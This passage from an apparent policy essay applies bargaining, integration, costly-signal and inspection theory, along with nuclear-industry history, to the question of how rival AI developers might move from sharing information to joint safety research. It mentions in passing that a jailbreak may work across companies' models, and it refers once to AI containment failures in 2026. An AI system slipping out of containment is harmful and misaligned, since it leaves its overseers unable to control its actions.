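If *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each party loses 5 a year without an agreement and *r* is 10 per cent a year, the average delay is one year. The delay doubles if *r* falls to 5 per cent. It rises to five years if *r* stays at 10 per cent but each party loses only 1 a year. Companies that lose little by going without joint research may therefore haggle over it for a long time.

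The formula describes the least efficient outcomes in the model, and real negotiators can usually compromise. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory is unclear about delay when many compromises are possible. A party can still use delay to show that it will not accept a poor offer.

Joint research gives companies more to bargain over than an exchange of warnings does. They must agree on whose models to use, who pays, what each must disclose and who may use the results. A permanent joint laboratory would fix these terms for years. In Fearon's model, parties agree sooner when the benefits last a short time. A six-month experiment should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent laboratory, provided neither company treats it as a precedent for later projects.

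Fearon's argument also helps interpret talks that produce little. If parties expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously, so they will discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The Paris call's weak wording on warnings between companies fits this description. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, reportedly took their cross-testing deal as far as a contract. By Fearon's reasoning, they probably thought they could enforce it but disagreed over the terms, although an unexpected legal problem would look the same from outside.

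### Functional spillover

The best-known account of how cooperation deepens is Ernst Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. It describes functional spillover, which begins when rivals share a technical task and find that they can't finish it without cooperating on something else.

In 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. National railways charged more to carry foreign coal, which undermined the common market in coal, so the authority had to deal with freight rates too. Companies and trade unions that had lobbied their own governments began to organise at the European level. By 1957 they and the new European officials supported further integration, and the six governments signed treaties on a general common market and on atomic energy.

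Among AI developers, the process might start with a disagreement over how serious a reported jailbreak is. The companies need a common scale to settle such disputes, and the Forum has proposed one. They then need common tests to apply the scale consistently. If the tests show that the same jailbreak works on every company's models, the companies will want to know why, and the best way to find out may be an experiment on several of those models.

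The last step is much larger than the others because the companies would have to reveal how they train their models. Functional pressure can show which steps would be useful, but someone still has to agree to them. France's parliament rejected a common European army in 1954, when the coal and steel authority was already operating. In 1965 Charles de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from the main European council for about seven months, partly to stop a move to majority voting. Haas himself, in the 1970s, described theories of regional integration as obsolescent.

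Companies can also respond to the pressure by cooperating less. If a common scale for rating jailbreaks leads to persistent disputes, they can drop it. European governments had given their coal and steel authority its own legal powers. The Forum's staff would have to push member companies to cooperate more deeply while answering to a board drawn from those same companies.

### Expert communities

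Ernst Haas's son Peter put more weight on specialists. He popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. Such experts gain influence when leaders face a technical problem they don't understand. The experts agree among themselves across borders, then advise their governments. Some take official posts and write the policies.

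His main example was the Mediterranean Action Plan of 1975, in which governments often hostile to each other agreed to work against pollution. Emanuel Adler gave a similar account of nuclear arms control in 1992. Around 1960, American strategists at RAND, Harvard and MIT worked out how enemies could both become safer by limiting certain weapons. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration, and scientists discussed the same ideas with Soviet colleagues at private conferences. In Adler's account, these ideas helped to produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The reasoning was that strong defences could tempt a country to strike first.

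AI safety researchers fit the definition well. They share a technical vocabulary, have written papers together and often have friends at competing companies. This makes it easier for them to agree on a useful experiment, but they need their employers' permission to run it.

The Mediterranean plan also shows how little expert agreement can achieve. It brought hostile governments together, but the experts could not get them to pay for a cleaner sea. Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure. In their account, governments reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful limits on dumping, they did not enforce the minimal targets that remained, and pollution increased.

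Relations between the United States and China give a more recent reason for doubt, because they show that expert ties can survive bad political relations without improving them. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. The two governments cooperated on AI far less during those years.

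### Costly signals

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one side could break a cycle of distrust by announcing a small concession, carrying it out on schedule and inviting a response without demanding one. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession would be larger. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries kept testing underground, so the treaty restricted them less than it appeared to.

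Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession shows good intentions only if a party planning to exploit its rival would not make it. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, which a government preparing to attack western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

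The previous section's repeated game helps show what makes a signal persuasive. Mutual cooperation was worth 10, mutual defection 4, and cheating a cooperative partner 12. An honest company gains 6 if it persuades its rival to cooperate, and a dishonest one gains 8, because it will then cheat. If sending a signal reduces both companies' payoffs by the same amount, the rival can't use it to tell them apart, because any reduction large enough to deter the dishonest company also deters the honest one. A persuasive signal must therefore reduce an honest company's payoff by less than 6 and a dishonest one's by more than 8.

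Admitting independent evaluators could meet this condition. Evaluators take up staff time at any company, but they are a much greater threat to one that is hiding a training run. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a weaker signal if outsiders can't see what it does in the meantime, because a company that kept training in secret could announce the same delay and lose almost nothing.

Starting small limits the damage a dishonest partner can do, but it may not reveal that the partner is dishonest. Suppose two companies divide the game above into a trial and a main project, and continue only if both cooperate in the trial. A dishonest company does better by cooperating in the trial and cheating afterwards, unless the trial makes up more than 80 per cent of the stakes. Years of exchanges about minor flaws are therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave in an experiment that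 could give it a lead.

Osgood's method also depends on how the rival interprets the gesture. A company that holds back a model may look careful, but its rivals may conclude that the model had technical problems or that the company wanted good publicity.

### Crisis

Many people expect cooperation to deepen after a disaster or a near miss, because leaders see how much they could lose and overrule the lawyers and managers who had objected. They set up an emergency arrangement that later becomes routine. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The superpowers agreed to set up a direct communications link eight months later.

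The events of 1963 also fit Osgood's account, and it is hard to know whether Kennedy's gesture would have worked without the fear the crisis had caused. Other frightening incidents seem to have had less effect. In the Able Archer crisis of 1983, one side's military exercise looked to the other like preparation for an attack. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* doubts that this or other Cold War near misses, including those caused by technical failure, did much to make governments more open to arms control.

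Crises also favour measures that leaders can announce quickly. A communications link is useful, but setting one up did not require either superpower to give up any weapons. After the AI containment failures of 2026, the largest American developers signed an accord under which each would arrange checks on itself. An accident can also make cooperation harder if each company hopes the public will blame only its rival.

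The four accounts differ about when joint research between companies that already share information should begin, and on what subject.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional spillover | Joint research begins where sharing has stalled on a question that no company can answer alone, such as why one jailbreak works on everyone's models. | Companies meet such questions for years, and each studies them separately or gives up. |
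| Expert communities | It begins among researchers who already know each other, on subjects where they agree. Executives approve it afterwards. | Researchers at rival companies repeatedly propose the same experiment and executives refuse, or executives start one between teams with no earlier ties. |
| Costly signals | It follows a step that would have hurt a dishonest company, and a comparable step by the rival. | Companies take such steps and rivals do not respond, or joint research begins without them. |
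| Crisis | It begins soon after a serious accident and deals with the cause of that accident. | A serious accident leads only to separate repairs, or joint research begins in a quiet period. |

### What inspectors see

Deeper cooperation usually requires each side to check on the other, which can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

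Inspections under an arms agreement must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the access needed to deter cheating would also give the inspecting side reason to break the agreement, the two sides can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections didn't carry this risk, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

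Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying, but not armies or air forces. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

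The severity of the conflict depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn while checking compliance. Suppose developer B promises not to train a model above a certain size, and developer A wants to check. The size of B's data centres and their electricity supply are partly visible from outside, as warships are. But B also uses the same chips to serve customers, so A would need to see records of what B ran on them. Those records could reveal B's training data, its methods and the failed experiments that A could then avoid repeating.

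In a simple example, A's access to B's training runs ranges from 0 to 10, and each step adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching B if it cheats. B gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, so deterring B requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, and A needs access of at least 6. B also loses 1 from the secrets revealed at each step, and the agreement is worth 5 to B. B will therefore accept access of no more than 5, and the two cannot reach a deal.

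A company's secrets are in one respect harder to protect than an army's. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state exploits what its inspectors learn by attacking or building more weapons, which ends the agreement. A developer, by contrast, could quietly use a rival's training method and still comply with the agreement. B's fear of this may prevent a deal even if A is completely honest about the pause.

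An independent evaluator can help by inspecting B and telling A only whether B has kept to the limit. This might reduce B's loss per step of access from 1 to 0.2. At an access level of 6, B then loses 1.2 and still gains 3.8 from the agreement. But A also has to believe the evaluator. If the evaluator reported only half of the breaches it found because it feared losing its access, the required access level would rise to 12, which is more than B could grant.

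Iraq's inspectors formally worked for the United Nations, but its experience shows that using outside inspectors doesn't reassure the inspected side if it thinks the information will reach its enemy. An evaluator that works inside several AI developers would need strict rules about which staff can see what information and how soon they can take a job with a competitor.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to verify, but can also extract more military intelligence from the same access. An AI system that reads developer B's training logs and reports only breaches would help, but if developer A controlled that system, A could also use it to look for B's best ideas.

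An article in the security publication War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds that some arms agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the competitors might have no comparable reason to hold back. The leader might then refuse to sign an agreement even if better inspections could show that everyone was complying.

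Joint research has a version of the same problem, because the researchers may need exactly the training details that an inspection agreement would be designed to hide. An evaluator that reports only "yes" or "no" would therefore be little use to them.

### Mutual inspection after Three Mile Island

The companies that run American nuclear plants moved from communicating poorly to inspecting each other. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had made the same mistake but recovered in time. No effective warning about the earlier incident had reached Three Mile Island.

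Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of 1979, and how all of them joined. As the title suggests, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

The Institute began with tasks that required fairly little of its members. It collected reports of unusual events, picked out the important ones and told every plant what to do about them. It also sent teams that included engineers from other operators to inspect plants. Later in the 1980s, it graded the plants and disclosed the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade was embarrassing.

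Embarrassment did not always work. The Institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Institute then told Philadelphia Electric's directors that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the Institute's private pressure depended on a regulator that could close a plant, which supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement.

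Several other conditions helped. Most operators sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so they competed for few customers. The industry's mutual insurer had an interest in the Institute's findings. The reports were confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold copies that the Institute had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality encouraged candour, but people living near a plant could not see how the inspectors had graded it.

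AI developers lack most of these advantages. They compete for the same customers, and an engineer inspecting a rival company would see the product itself. The nuclear inspectors could compare a plant with well-understood operating standards, many of which came from the US Navy. AI evaluators are still working out what good practice is, and the models they test may be obsolete within a year. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a developer that got the lowest grade from its peers could keep selling its models.

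The electricity industry also set up a common research institute in the early 1970s, years before its companies agreed to inspect each other. This order doesn't fit well with the expectation that information sharing leads to joint research. Reactor operators could share research easily because they were only customers of the manufacturers, who owned the valuable designs. AI developers, however, can probably let an outsider check their safety procedures more easily than they can share the research behind their models.

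### Safety technology between nuclear rivals

Nuclear-armed states have sometimes helped their enemies make weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examined why they helped in some cases and refused in others. He found that much depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can explain a simple device in a lecture, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pass on by working together. This is hard to teach without revealing one's own designs. Rivals are more likely to take that risk if their scientists already trust each other.

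The simple case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States explained to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, and that December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the approach in a public speech. Neither side had to inspect the other's warheads, and the United States wanted the Soviet Union to copy the idea because Americans would be among the victims if a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders.

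By the 1990s the technology had become more complex, and safety devices were built deeper into the weapons. American and Russian scientists could still work together, partly because they had started before the Soviet Union collapsed. In August and September 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The heads of the main weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. The scientists also worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, because both governments feared thieves would take advantage of the disorder in Russia to steal it.

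Cooperation with China went less far. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that work on nuclear science, power and civil safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States led in every field. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but the Clinton administration reportedly declined to share its nuclear weapon locks for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China of nuclear espionage in 1999.

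Civil cooperation later recovered, then declined again. About ten years ago, the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work, according to NTI (2026), a nuclear-risk non-profit. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Their contacts haven't prevented the decline, but they may make it easier to resume cooperation, as the 1988 experiment did for Russia.

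RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI from the case of the locks. Early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but governments would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting than technical work, which might advance a rival's capabilities. These lessons are in tension because experts who only compare procedures learn less about each other's competence and honesty than experts who run an experiment together.

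Sharing AI safety methods differs from sharing warhead locks most clearly in what the recipient gains. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and the Soviet Union could not use it to compete for customers. Many AI safety methods also improve the product, so sharing them can help a rival commercially. A president could decide that a safer enemy would benefit the whole country, but a chief executive has to justify to shareholders any help given to a competitor.

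Most AI safety methods also seem closer to the warhead technology of the 1990s than to the early locks, because much of the skill lies in choices about data and training that published papers leave out. But AI researchers change employers far more freely than weapons scientists did, so some of this tacit knowledge reaches rivals without any agreement. A developer therefore protects less by refusing to work with them.
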